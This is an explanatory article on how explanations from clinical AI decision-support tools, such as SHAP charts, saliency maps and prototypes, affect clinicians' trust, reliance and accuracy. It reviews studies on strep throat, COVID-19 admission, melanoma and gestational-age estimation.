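# Why explanations can lower clinicians' trust in AI decision support

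## AI advice, explanations and the measurement of trust

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient, such as the chance of a heart attack in the near future or whether a sore throat is bacterial. Many of these systems now use machine-learning models with millions of parameters, and even the people who built a model cannot tell just by inspecting it why it gave a patient a particular result. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that try to provide the reason. An explanation here is the information a clinician sees, alongside a prediction, about why the model made that prediction.

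Developers add explanations because they expect them to increase clinicians' trust, meaning the attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation. In several user studies, however, some clinicians trusted the system less, or became less willing to use it, after seeing why it had reached its prediction. A negative response is a fall in one clinician's trust or willingness to use the system when an explanation is added to the same prediction. To detect one, a researcher needs a prediction-only condition, in which clinicians see the AI's output without an explanation, and a usable measure of trust. Trust is harder to measure than one might expect, partly because the word "explanation" covers very different things on the screen.

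### One patient, five kinds of explanation

When a patient with a sore throat sends a smartphone photograph to a telehealth service, the clinician has to decide whether the cause is streptococcal bacteria, which antibiotics can treat, or a virus, which they can't. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave this task to 121 telehealth providers, who saw each patient's age, sex, symptoms and photograph. A model built for this task would take the photograph's pixel values as input and output a single result, positive or negative for strep throat. The researchers used a mock-up of such software, wrote its outputs by hand and made all of them correct. A clinician shown only the prediction would see "positive" or "negative" without an explanation.

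One group in the experiment also saw a small bar chart, with a bar for each of four signs: strawberry tongue, redness, pus and enlarged tonsils. Bars above zero supported a positive result, and bars below zero supported a negative one. SHAP, a common way to compute such bars, divides a prediction among the input features and gives each a positive or negative contribution. The software evaluates the trained model on different sets of features and averages what each feature adds, as *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* describes.

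A simplified example with two signs and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model puts the chance of strep at 30% with neither sign, 50% with only the information about pus, 40% with only the information about the tonsils, and 70% with both. Pus adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the tonsils, so its bar is the average, 25 points. The tonsils add 10 or 20, so their bar is 15. Together the bars make 40 points, the difference between 30% and 70%. The bars account for the model's output and not for the illness, so a clinician can see from a tall bar that pus raised the estimate, but not whether it should have.

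A saliency map is a heatmap, laid over the photograph, of the regions to which the model's output is most sensitive. The software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels accordingly. In our patient's photograph, it might highlight the tonsils in red. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe saliency maps as the most common form of explanation in medical imaging. They identify the main weakness as that the maps show which regions affected the output, but not which features within them did. The map would highlight the tonsils whether the model had responded to pus, swelling or the reflection of the phone's flash.

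Prototype explanations try to show what the model detected in an image by displaying parts of training images that it scores as similar. A clinician might see a patch of this patient's throat beside a patch from an earlier patient's. The prototype models that Nicolson and colleagues describe calculate their predictions from these comparisons, by scoring the resemblance between patches and weighting the scores. Gomez and colleagues instead showed another group of providers four whole photographs, two of similar throats with the same result and two with the opposite result. The researchers had picked the similar ones by eye. The two kinds of display would look much alike on screen, but only the prototype display shows any of how the model reached its prediction.

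A counterfactual explanation tells the clinician what would have to be different for the output to change, such as that a patient's throat would have been classified as negative if it had no pus. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, built one into a system that predicts heart attacks from a patient's record. Their screen showed each past visit as a set of grey dots, one for each diagnosed condition. When the explanation was on, the conditions that most influenced the prediction turned blue, and yellow dots marked conditions missing from the record that would have changed it. A short written summary appeared under the result. Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images because the software has to generate an altered picture. Nicolson and colleagues note that such methods offer limited guarantees that the picture is medically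 plausible.

Last, the screen might read "positive, 83%". The 83% is a confidence score, the model's stated probability that its prediction is correct. It is debatable whether this counts as an explanation, since it gives the model's level of certainty but no reason for the prediction. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review, lists confidence scores among the types of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the model's certainty as a property of the system. Gomez and colleagues used the word "explanation" even more broadly. Their remaining group saw the AI's sensitivity and specificity next to those of the rapid strep test, and these figures are the same for every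 patient.

Of the 82 healthcare user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 58 showed some form of feature importance, such as SHAP bars or heatmaps, while 14 used examples and 8 used counterfactuals. SHAP was the most common method, appearing in 17 studies. General claims about how clinicians react to explanations therefore rest mostly on studies of feature importance.

The way an explanation is presented also matters. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with another feature-based method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported more trust and better comprehension with Occlusion-1. After the researchers controlled for format, however, the only difference that remained was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that participants preferred text. Clinicians may also want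 different explanations at different times. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, eight interviewees favoured a combination of explanation types. Most thought SHAP was excellent for a first look and wanted counterfactuals for predictions that seemed uncertain.

### Why developers expected trust to rise

Panigutti and colleagues argue for explanations on the grounds that a clinician who gets a surprising result from a black-box system cannot investigate it or weigh it against other diagnoses. An explanation should give her a sense of how the system works, and people tend to trust what they can follow. Nicolson and colleagues hypothesized that explanations improve trust, that trust leads clinicians to rely more on the model, and that performance improves because clinicians have more information. Rosenbacke and colleagues remark that earlier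 reviews consistently speculated that explanations could increase trust, but without the most recent empirical evidence from clinical settings.

An explanation may fail to improve a clinician's understanding of an AI system, and better understanding may fail to raise trust. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians rated a system's recommendation alone and then with an explanation, and neither their trust nor their understanding of how the model had produced the recommendation changed significantly. If an explanation does not improve understanding, there is little reason to expect it to raise trust. If it does, the clinician may see that the model's reason for its recommendation is poor. The basic argument for explanations is that they let clinicians check the system, and a useful check must be able to reveal problems as well as reassure.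 Panigutti and colleagues describe the ideal as calibration, in which clinicians adjust their trust to the system's actual reliability, so that a fall in trust is sometimes the right outcome.

### Trust, reliance, willingness and confidence

User studies measure at least four things that people often lump together as trust. Trust itself is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, meaning how much the system's advice changes the clinician's decision. Willingness to use the system is an intention. Confidence in one's own decision is a belief about oneself and is separate from the model's confidence score.

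Clinicians' willingness to use a system may not match their trust in it. A junior doctor on a night shift may follow software she distrusts because she has nothing better, and a consultant may think a system is accurate but still not want it in the clinic. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite a study in which users worried about who would be liable if they followed the model and the patient had a bad outcome, a worry that even a perfectly accurate model would not remove.

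Gomez and colleagues found a clear split between what providers did and how they felt. They first gave providers the Centor Score, a standard rule that adds up points for signs and symptoms of strep throat, and then gave them the AI with one of its explanations. Providers agreed with the AI more often than with the score, yet they reported trusting it less and asked for more in-person tests to confirm the result. This is not evidence that explanations lower trust, because no group saw the AI without supporting information. Agreement is also only a rough measure of reliance in this study, because the AI was always right and a provider who read the photograph well would agree with it even if she ignored it.

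Clinicians' decisions can also improve without a change in their confidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and others in which physicians without specialist training in radiology read X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with annotations on the image. Neither their trust nor their confidence in their diagnoses changed meaningfully. In the gestational-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, sonographers' confidence in their estimates rose slightly with explanations, while trust and reliance did not change significantly. Sonographers also became less comfortable with using such software in practice, but the researchers asked about this only at the beginning and end of the study, so the explanations may not have caused the change.

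None of this would matter much if researchers kept the four apart, but they often don't. One study of 13 radiologists in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues took the radiologists' confidence scores as its marker of trust. Panigutti and colleagues treat a change in the clinician's estimate as an implicit measure of trust, though they also ask about trust directly. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reserve the word "reliance" for a willingness to hand control of the decision to the machine. By that strict definition they find it in only 2 of their 82 studies, against 30 or so that cover trust, 22 that cover confidence and 15 that cover intention to use. (They file shifts in a clinician's decision, the thing that counts as reliance here, under "explanation power".)

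### What a rating scale can register

Most researchers measure trust by asking participants how far they agree with a statement such as "I trust the algorithm", often on a scale from 1 to 5. Nicolson and colleagues asked separately about "I distrust the algorithm", which was sensible because a person who does not report trusting an algorithm can also not distrust it. Panigutti and colleagues measured components of trust by asking whether the system seemed reliable, predictable and efficient.

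Answers to questions about trust are hard to compare across studies. The quantitative studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues collected used scales with 5, 6, 7 or 10 grades. A fall of one grade is a quarter of the range on a 5-grade scale but only a ninth on a 10-grade scale. The questions also vary. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most research teams wrote their own questionnaires and that almost none reused questions from a previous study. If one team reports a drop in trust and another does not, the difference may be due to the clinicians or to the questions they were asked.

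Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish cognition-based trust, a reasoned judgement that the system is clear and competent, from affect-based trust, which comes from feelings and past experience. All ten studies in their review measured cognition-based trust, but only two examined affect-based trust. In most of these studies, a clinician who accepts that the system is competent but feels uneasy about it would count as trusting it.

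### Putting a number on reliance

Reliance leaves a trace that does not depend on anyone's opinion, provided that the researcher records what the clinician thought beforehand. The usual procedure is to ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, had 32 physicians rate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts, for example, and then gave each physician a figure from one of two AI systems, only one of which came with an explanation. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the clinician's first estimate and the AI's estimate that the clinician moves after seeing the advice:

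weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the clinician kept her original estimate, 0.5 that she moved halfway to the AI's figure, and 1 that she adopted it. A weight above 1 means that she moved past the AI's figure, and a negative weight means that she moved away from it. In the heart-attack study, the median weight was 0.31 when the system gave an explanation, higher than when it gave none. With the AI's suggestion fixed at 100%, a provider who began at 40% and had a weight of 0.31 would end at about 59%.

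The formula is undefined when the clinician and the model already agree, because the denominator is then zero. Panigutti and colleagues had to discard two participants who gave 100% as their first estimate. When the two nearly agree, even a trivial adjustment can give a huge weight because it is divided by a tiny gap, so Nicolson and colleagues leave out cases in which clinician and model differ by less than a week.

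A less obvious problem is that Panigutti and colleagues use the absolute size of both differences, so their version of the formula can never be negative. Someone who starts at 60%, sees the AI's 100% and moves down to 50% would score 0.25, the same as someone who moves up to 70%. The signed formula gives −0.25 for the move down. The absolute version therefore hides the cases that matter to anyone interested in clinicians who react against an explanation.

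Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Nicolson and colleagues address this with a second measure, which sorts each case into one of three categories. The category depends on whether the clinician's final estimate was closer to the AI's than her first estimate was, and whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than her first.

| | AI more accurate than the clinician's first estimate | AI not more accurate |
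|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved towards the AI | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician did not move towards the AI | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

This scheme spares researchers from deciding how close an estimate must be to count as correct. However, it needs cases in which the AI is wrong, and the heart-attack and strep-throat studies used only correct predictions, so neither could have detected over-reliance.

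The scheme has its own limitation, as a hypothetical case shows. A clinician looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a pregnancy is at 30 weeks. The AI predicts 26 weeks, and the true figure is 27. Her estimate is off by three weeks and the AI's by one, so she should move towards the AI's. She revises her estimate to 28 weeks when she sees the prediction alone, but only to 29 when it comes with an explanation.

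| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 30 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Final estimate | 28 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Weight of advice | (30 − 28) / (30 − 26) = 0.5 | (30 − 29) / (30 − 26) = 0.25 |
| Final error | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Category | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The explanation halved her reliance and doubled her error, but the category is the same in both columns because it records only that she moved towards a more accurate model, not how far. If the explanation had put her off so thoroughly that she stayed at 30, the category would have changed to under-reliance. Weight of advice does measure the partial drop in reliance, but not whether that drop was a mistake. If the true age had been 31 weeks, the AI would have been five weeks out and the clinician's initial estimate only one. Both movements would then count as over-reliance,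 and the explanation that held her at 29 instead of 28 would have cut her final error from three weeks to two.

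## How many clinicians lose trust, and which ones

Researchers can correctly report that explanations raised average trust even when some participants trusted the system less. Suppose that 20 clinicians rate their trust from 1 to 10, first with the prediction alone and then with an explanation. Twelve ratings rise by a point, five fall by a point and three stay the same. The average rises by 0.35 points, so the paper reports an increase, although a quarter of the clinicians lost trust. If ten ratings had risen by a point and ten had fallen by a point, the average would not have changed and the paper would have reported no effect.

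The share of studies that report a fall in trust is a poor guide to the share of clinicians whose trust falls. Many clinicians could lose trust even if almost no study reported a fall. Most papers publish only an average, so reviewers can count the studies that report a fall but not the clinicians who lost trust.

### What the reviews count

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched two databases in March 2023, screened 778 articles and kept ten in which researchers had measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust increased in five of the ten. In two others it could rise or fall, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation, but both studies came from one team (Naiseh and colleagues), so they are not quite independent evidence. In their abstract, the reviewers report that the remaining three found no significant effect. This slightly overstates what one of them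 showed. That study involved two physicians and mainly produced a way of scoring trust, and the reviewers list it in their discussion as reaching no conclusion.

The five positive results are weaker than the tally suggests. For one, the reviewers could not establish how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust. Another comes from a survey of ten doctors. The two largest samples, 295 physicians in Taiwan and 86 radiographers in the UK, also came from surveys. The physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI if they thought its results were explainable, but this is a correlation between two opinions and does not show that anyone's trust changed. The reviewers' summary table lists no intervention for the UK survey. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or worse in all ten studies.

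A newer and larger tally, for medical imaging, comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Of these, 33 measured trust or confidence with a dedicated instrument, usually a questionnaire. The reviewers classed 24 of the 33 as showing an increase, 7 as mixed, 1 as showing no effect and 1 as showing a decrease.

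This tally is weaker evidence than it appears that explanations rarely lower trust, because studies counted as showing an "increase" did not always measure one. In 20 of the 51 studies, clinicians rated the explanations without any comparison condition. For example, the reviewers cite a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high marks for trust, but such a survey can't show that the heatmaps caused that trust. The study the reviewers consider the most rigorous also lacked a comparison without explanations. Its researchers randomly assigned 118 participants, whom the reviewers describe as non-experts, to one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactuals reported the most trust. Because every participant got an explanation, the result can't show whether any of the three lowered trust compared with the prediction alone.

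The mixed category is just as hard to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues say mixed results often depended on the type of explanation or the clinicians' expertise. A study in which one heatmap raised trust a lot and another raised it a little would count as mixed, even if no participant lost trust.

The single decrease in trust came from a study of ten radiologists who read prostate MRI scans with heatmap-style explanations. They complained that the highlighted areas did not locate the lesions accurately. The evidence is a little unclear, because the reviewers call the result decreased trust in one passage and low trust in another, and only a decrease would be a negative response. In another study, seven radiologists did the same kind of task with an interactive explanation built on clinical concepts, and the reviewers recorded a positive effect on trust. The samples are tiny and the designs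 differ, but the contrast suggests that radiologists don't distrust explanations as such.

Studies in this field are usually small. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, looked at 31 evaluations of clinical decision support from highly ranked journals and conferences and found that the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. In the imaging review, the median was 10. If one clinician in five loses trust, a ten-person study would include about two of them, and about 11% of such studies would include none. When a study does include two, the researchers will struggle to tell them apart from two people who answered the questionnaire carelessly.

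Gambetti and colleagues conclude that explanations generally improve trust and diagnostic confidence, though they often add to cognitive load. All three reviews agree that explanations usually raise average trust. Finding out how many clinicians lose trust requires looking within individual studies.

### Twenty-three clinicians and a COVID-19 tool

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, the study in which average trust and understanding did not change significantly, gives the fullest count of clinicians who lost trust. Its 23 participants were mostly doctors, with a few nurses and a pharmacist, all treating patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. The software, CORONET, helps clinicians decide whether to admit these patients to hospital. It scores each patient from 0 to 3 and advises discharge below 1.0 and admission above it.

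Each participant worked through five invented cases with only the recommendation and the score, then rated seven statements about CORONET from 1 to 7. They then worked through five more cases with two additional charts and rated the same statements again. One chart was a scatter plot that placed the patient among all the patients in the training data, coloured by their outcomes, and the other was a SHAP bar chart.

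In the abstract, the researchers report negative effects for "a significant set of participants". They can't mean statistically significant, because none of the seven average ratings changed significantly. The effects they list are confirmation bias, extra effort and over-reliance on the model. None of these is a loss of trust, and over-reliance is close to the opposite. The evidence for confirmation bias comes from decision times. Clinicians who followed CORONET took a median of 48 seconds per case without the explanation and 38 seconds with it. Those who overruled it took 61 seconds without the explanation and 84 with it, although that difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that the charts reassured people who already agreed with the tool, so they decided faster.

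In their conclusion, the researchers put the affected group at 17–35% of participants. That range comes from individual changes in the ratings, which they published for five of the seven statements. The changes are listed below, converted from percentages into numbers of people.

| Statement (shortened) | Rating went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the information CORONET provides | 8 | 10 | 5 |
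| It helps me make safe decisions | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| I felt reassured when it agreed with my initial decision | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| I understand when and why it may be wrong | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| It helps when I am less confident about what to do | 12 | 6 | 5 |

None of the statements mentions trust, but the researchers treated three as measures of it: those about safe decisions, reassurance and help when less confident. On each of these, between 5 and 8 of the 23 clinicians (22–35%) gave a lower rating after seeing explanations. The 17% at the bottom of the published range is for the statement about understanding when CORONET may be wrong. Clinicians who feel less sure about when a tool fails might well trust it less, but these clinicians did not say so. After each set of cases, participants were also asked whether they would use CORONET in practice, and the average answer did not change significantly.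 The paper gives no individual counts for that question, so the number of clinicians who became less willing to use it is unknown.

Reassurance is the only one of the five statements on which more clinicians lowered their rating than raised it. It is also an odd kind of trust, because it applies only when the tool recommended what the clinician already intended to do. A lower rating presumably means that the clinician found the tool's agreement less reassuring once she saw its reasons. That could be sensible, since a colleague who reaches your diagnosis for a bad reason gives you no new grounds for believing it.

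These lower ratings may not all have been responses to the explanations. The main reason for doubt is that the two sets of cases involved different patients, in the same order for everyone. Nobody in this experiment saw the same prediction twice, so none of the lower ratings strictly counts as a negative response.

The order also meant that clinicians had seen more of the tool's errors by the second round of ratings than by the first. Each set included one patient whom CORONET wrongly advised sending home. In the first set, 15 of the 23 clinicians followed that advice, and in the second, 11 did. A clinician who noticed both errors might have rated the tool lower the second time for that reason alone, even without a bar chart.

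Some participants may have rushed. The researchers expected the questionnaire to take about 30 minutes, but the median participant finished in 16. Nine people took less than 15 minutes, and spent under six minutes in total on decisions about the ten patients.

Even a careful person who answers the same question twice on a seven-point scale will sometimes pick a different number the second time. These random changes should be upward about as often as downward. On the statement about safe decisions, six people raised their rating and six lowered it, as we would expect from random changes. On reassurance, 13 people changed their rating, and 8 of them lowered it. If each of the 13 had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 58% of the time.

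One result suggests that some of the drops in ratings were more than random slips. Changes in clinicians' understanding of CORONET's errors correlated with changes in how reassured they felt (0.76), so those whose understanding fell also tended to feel less reassured. This was the only correlation between changes in ratings that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Random slips on separate questions would not produce it, but a clinician who got bored and marked everything a point lower would. The result is therefore some evidence, though not conclusive, that a few people came away both more puzzled and less reassured.

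The researchers did not ask the people whose ratings had dropped why they trusted the tool less. They suggest that the charts may have contained too much information, or that the explanation differed from what participants expected or from their own assessment of the patient. They also mention prior scepticism about machine learning. Some participants left general comments on the tool, including "Easy to use but differed a lot with my clinical assessment". Another had tried the app and noticed that most of the score seemed to come from NEWS, a standard score based on vital signs, and concluded that CORONET would not add much for many patients. That is a good reason to lose interest in a tool, and a SHAP chart can reveal it. But the paper does not link the comments to the ratings, so we can't tell whether this person's trust fell.

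### Disagreeing that trust rose

A second figure for individuals comes from a survey of pathologists by Evans and others, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe in their review. The pathologists saw tissue images on which the software had highlighted the areas that determined whether its prediction had high or low confidence. About 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, about 10% disagreed and the rest were undecided. The reviewers count this as a study in which trust increased.

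The 10% who disagreed that their trust had increased may include pathologists whose trust had not changed as well as those who lost trust. The number who lost trust could therefore be anywhere from none of the 10% to all of them, plus an unknown number of the undecided. The study had at most 31 participants, so 10% is only two or three people.

Questions that ask only whether trust increased are not rare. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected questionnaire items that include the statements that XAI increases clinicians' trust in machine decisions and that an application enhances the user's trust in AI predictions. Neither lets participants report a fall in trust. Other researchers asked participants whether they trusted the AI's assistance, which can reveal a fall if participants answer both with and without the explanation. A better single question, also in the collection, asked whether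 something had affected the participant's trust in the system, which allows an answer in either direction.

### The melanoma study

The largest study with repeated ratings of the same cases is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). The 116 clinicians who completed it were nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each looked at 15 close-up photographs of skin lesions (14 different ones and a repeat) and decided whether each lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Most did this three times, at least two weeks apart. They had no AI in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the same diagnosis with an explanation in the third. The explanation named and outlined the features the model had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and indicated whether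 the evidence for each was strong or weak.

After each diagnosis in the second and third rounds, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that trust was on average 17.5% higher with the explanation, a highly significant increase. This comparison is much better than the one in the CORONET study because the same person rated the same prediction on the same lesion with and without an explanation.

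The 17.5% needs some care, however, because average trust in points rose much less. The researchers report these averages separately for predictions about which the AI was confident and unsure. Combining the two groups gives an average of about 6.7 in the second round and about 6.95 in the third, a rise of a quarter of a point, or roughly 3.5%. The gap probably arises because they calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages, which gives rises more weight than falls. For example, if one clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 and another's falls from 4 to 2, the changes are a 100% rise and a 50% fall. These average to a 25% rise, although the clinicians' combined trust is unchanged.

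A quarter of a point is a small shift, so trust could still have fallen for many individual participants. The article plots each participant's average trust in both rounds and joins the two points with a line, so the figure shows the falls, but the article does not report how many there were. The data are public, so counting them would not be difficult, and the count would be the most useful single addition to the evidence on this question.

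The study did report individual changes in diagnostic accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2% with the explanation, which was not a significant change, but 52 clinicians improved, 34 (29%) got worse and 30 stayed the same. There is no reason to assume that these 34 are the clinicians who lost trust. Some of the individual changes are also due to chance, because each person saw only about seven melanomas and seven moles, so one changed answer can shift a clinician's score by about seven percentage points. Chance would also affect a count of clinicians whose trust fell, but less so, because each clinician's average trust comes from about 15 ratings on a ten-point scale.

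Another weakness of the design is that explanations always came last, when most of the clinicians were looking at the same lesions for the third time. Some of them may have grown used to the AI over the weeks, and without a group that saw the plain predictions twice, the effect of familiarity can't be separated from the effect of the explanations. If familiarity raised everyone's trust a little, it would have hidden some of the drops in trust.

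### Does experience predict the response?

Studies relevant to whether experts or novices are more likely to lose trust tend to measure accuracy instead. Experts might be more likely to lose it because they know enough to find fault with a bad explanation, or novices might be because they can't follow a technical one.

The experiment by Gaube and others, which tested annotated X-rays, measured both trust and accuracy. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it included 117 physicians from internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. The two groups did not differ in trust. The improvement in accuracy was significant for the non-radiologists (P = .042) but not for the radiologists (P = .12). This doesn't show that the groups responded differently, which would require directly testing the difference between the two improvements.

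In the melanoma study, explanations improved accuracy slightly more for clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique of examining skin lesions under magnification (a correlation of 0.2). Those who reported rarely using dermoscopy did best with the AI diagnosis alone and had the largest drop in accuracy when explanations were added. Chanda and colleagues think this is because their explanations used specialist vocabulary, which helps people who already know it. They had trust ratings for all 116 clinicians but didn't report how trust varied with experience. The explanations may have confused the least experienced clinicians, but we can't tell whether that lowered or raised their trust in the AI.

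In one study from the imaging review, 16 readers saw similar past cases alongside the AI's advice, and accuracy improved most among the specialists. Ud Din and colleagues list expertise among the factors that the mixed results on trust depended on, but both of their examples concern differences in the kind of explanation. They do not say whether experts or novices were more likely to lose trust.

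The CORONET researchers suggest that less experienced clinicians trust the model more. Participants who rated their own knowledge of these patients as lower tended to find CORONET more helpful (correlation −0.48), but they had seen only the score at that point, so this doesn't show who reacted badly to the explanation. Participants whose satisfaction rose after they saw the explanation tended to be those who found the bar chart easy to read, though the correlation was modest (0.44). This suggests that being able to read the chart may matter more than years in the job. Researchers could easily test this by asking participants to interpret a chart before the experiment starts.

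The particular case may matter more than anything about the clinician. In the melanoma study, trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when she disagreed. That 2.75-point gap is more than ten times the average change that came with explanations. When they agreed, trust in the third round was also very slightly higher if the AI named features the clinician had picked out in the first round (a correlation of 0.09). The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and weakly negative for harmless moles. The AI's most common explanation for moles was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that only looks like a melanoma, and many participants did not accept it. A dermatologist could therefore respond negatively to one photograph and positively to the next, and her average would not show either response.

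"Which clinicians lose trust?" may be partly the wrong question. Nobody has yet shown that expertise, experience or specialty predicts a fall in trust when an explanation is added. Of these studies, those that measured trust either found no difference between groups or didn't report the comparison.

### Is there a figure for the "sizeable minority"?

The only counts of individual clinicians on anything close to trust come from *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, where 5 to 8 of 23 gave a lower rating. The sample is so small that these counts leave wide uncertainty. If 5 of 23 give a lower rating, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar clinicians who would do so is about 10% to 42%. For 8 of 23, it is about 19% to 55%, so the share could be more than half.

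Those intervals reflect only chance differences in who took part. They are valid only if every lower rating was a real reaction to the explanation, but some probably came from the change of patients, the second error or a misclick. Without these, the true share could be a good deal lower, perhaps close to zero. The pathologists' 10% doesn't help bound the share, because it combines people who lost trust with people whose trust didn't change. The melanoma study could provide a much better estimate but so far has not. Nicolson and colleagues report results for each person in their gestational-age study, but it included only ten sonographers.

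The counts therefore don't support a range for the share of clinicians who respond negatively. In one experiment, between a fifth and a third of 23 clinicians gave lower ratings on trust-related statements after seeing explanations for a different set of patients. "A sizeable minority" fairly describes those ratings, but applying it to clinicians in general is still a guess.

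## Ten sonographers, one by one

The gestational-age study by Nicolson and colleagues had fewer than half as many participants as the CORONET study, but its design was better suited to finding negative responses. Each participant saw the same predictions for the same images twice, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers also published each participant's change in accuracy next to their comments on the explanations. Nine of the ten participants were sonographers and one was an obstetric registrar. Most scanned pregnant women every day, and four had at least ten years' experience.

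### Estimating age from a picture

Gestational age is the length of a pregnancy so far, in weeks. According to *The use of machine learning in obstetric ultrasound*, a thesis from the University of Oxford, the gold standard for estimating it is to measure the fetus from crown to rump between 11 and 14 weeks. Later in pregnancy, sonographers usually measure structures such as the head and compare the result with a growth chart. In this study, they had to estimate the age from the appearance of a fetal head in a still ultrasound image, without being able to measure anything. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) explains that the images were screenshots at unknown zoom levels, which made measurements unreliable. The researchers also wanted to test AI support for settings where nobody takes measurements.

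The study had three stages, at least 24 hours apart, and participants judged 65 images in each. In the first stage they worked alone and marked the parts of each image they found most useful. In the second they also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks, such as 18–20 weeks. In the third they saw the same estimates with a prototype explanation. The screen showed four patches from training images beside the most similar areas of the current image, with heatmaps and boxes to mark them. On average, these four patches accounted for 79% of the model's output. The researchers told participants to read the display as "this looks like that", meaning that the highlighted areas looked alike and therefore the fetus was in the stated age range.

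Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2022) had tried an earlier version on one clinician in *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*. The clinician's average error fell from 23.3 days to 9.2 with the predictions, and by another 0.8 days with explanations. They planned to recruit 30 sonographers for the full study, but ten took part.

### Slightly better estimates, slightly less trust

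In the full study, the predictions cut the average error from 23.5 days in the first stage to 15.7 in the second (p = 0.008). With explanations, it was 14.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model's own average error on these images was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

The sonographers had some reason to be wary of the model. The University of Oxford describes another algorithm that estimates gestational age from the appearance of the image, with an average error of 3 days in the second trimester and 4 in the third. The comparison isn't quite fair because the test images differed, and the 65 images in this study happened to be harder than most in their dataset. Still, a model that is typically off by more than a week will sometimes give an estimate that looks wrong to an experienced sonographer.

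After the second and third stages, participants rated their agreement with statements about the model from 1 to 5. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 (p = 0.45), and average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10 (p = 0.084). Summed over the ten participants, that is a net loss of three points of trust and a net gain of six points of distrust. Across all the trust statements, ratings shifted by an average of 0.30 points towards less trust, but the change was not significant for any single statement.

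Reliance, by contrast, rose slightly. Participants' estimates fell within the model's range 70% of the time with the prediction alone and 73% with the explanation. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Neither change was significant.

Nicolson concluded in his thesis that explanations reduced trust. But in the journal article a year later, Nicolson and colleagues reported no significant effect and said any signal pointed towards a decrease. The article's wording fits the averages better, but ten people are too few to rule out a real fall. If individual changes in trust typically varied by about a point, a study of this size would detect a true average fall of 0.3 points only about one time in eight.

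### What happened to each participant

The table lists participants by their numbers in the study. A negative change means the participant's average error was smaller with explanations than with the prediction alone. The researchers gave exact agreement figures for only five participants.

| Participant | Change in error (days) | Agreement with the model | Comment on the explanations (shortened) |
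|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | 49% → 98% | Showed the area the model used and "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
| 1 | −7.1 | 29% → 37% | Indicated where to look, but was sometimes "completely off" |
| 2 | −5.9 | not given | Would feel more confident scanning in real time and measuring the cerebellum |
| 3 | −2.8 | not given | Had little influence; some related to fetuses of completely different ages |
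| 4 | −1.1 | 100% → 100% | "Helped in estimation" |
| 5 | −0.2 | not given | "Very confusing"; highlighted areas often bore no relation to the image |
| 6 | +0.4 | 100% → 100% | Not very useful; proof of accuracy would be explanation enough |
| 7 | +1.2 | not given | Made no clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | 97% → 69% | "Made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |
| 9 | +4.6 | not given | Interesting to see how the AI reached its answer |

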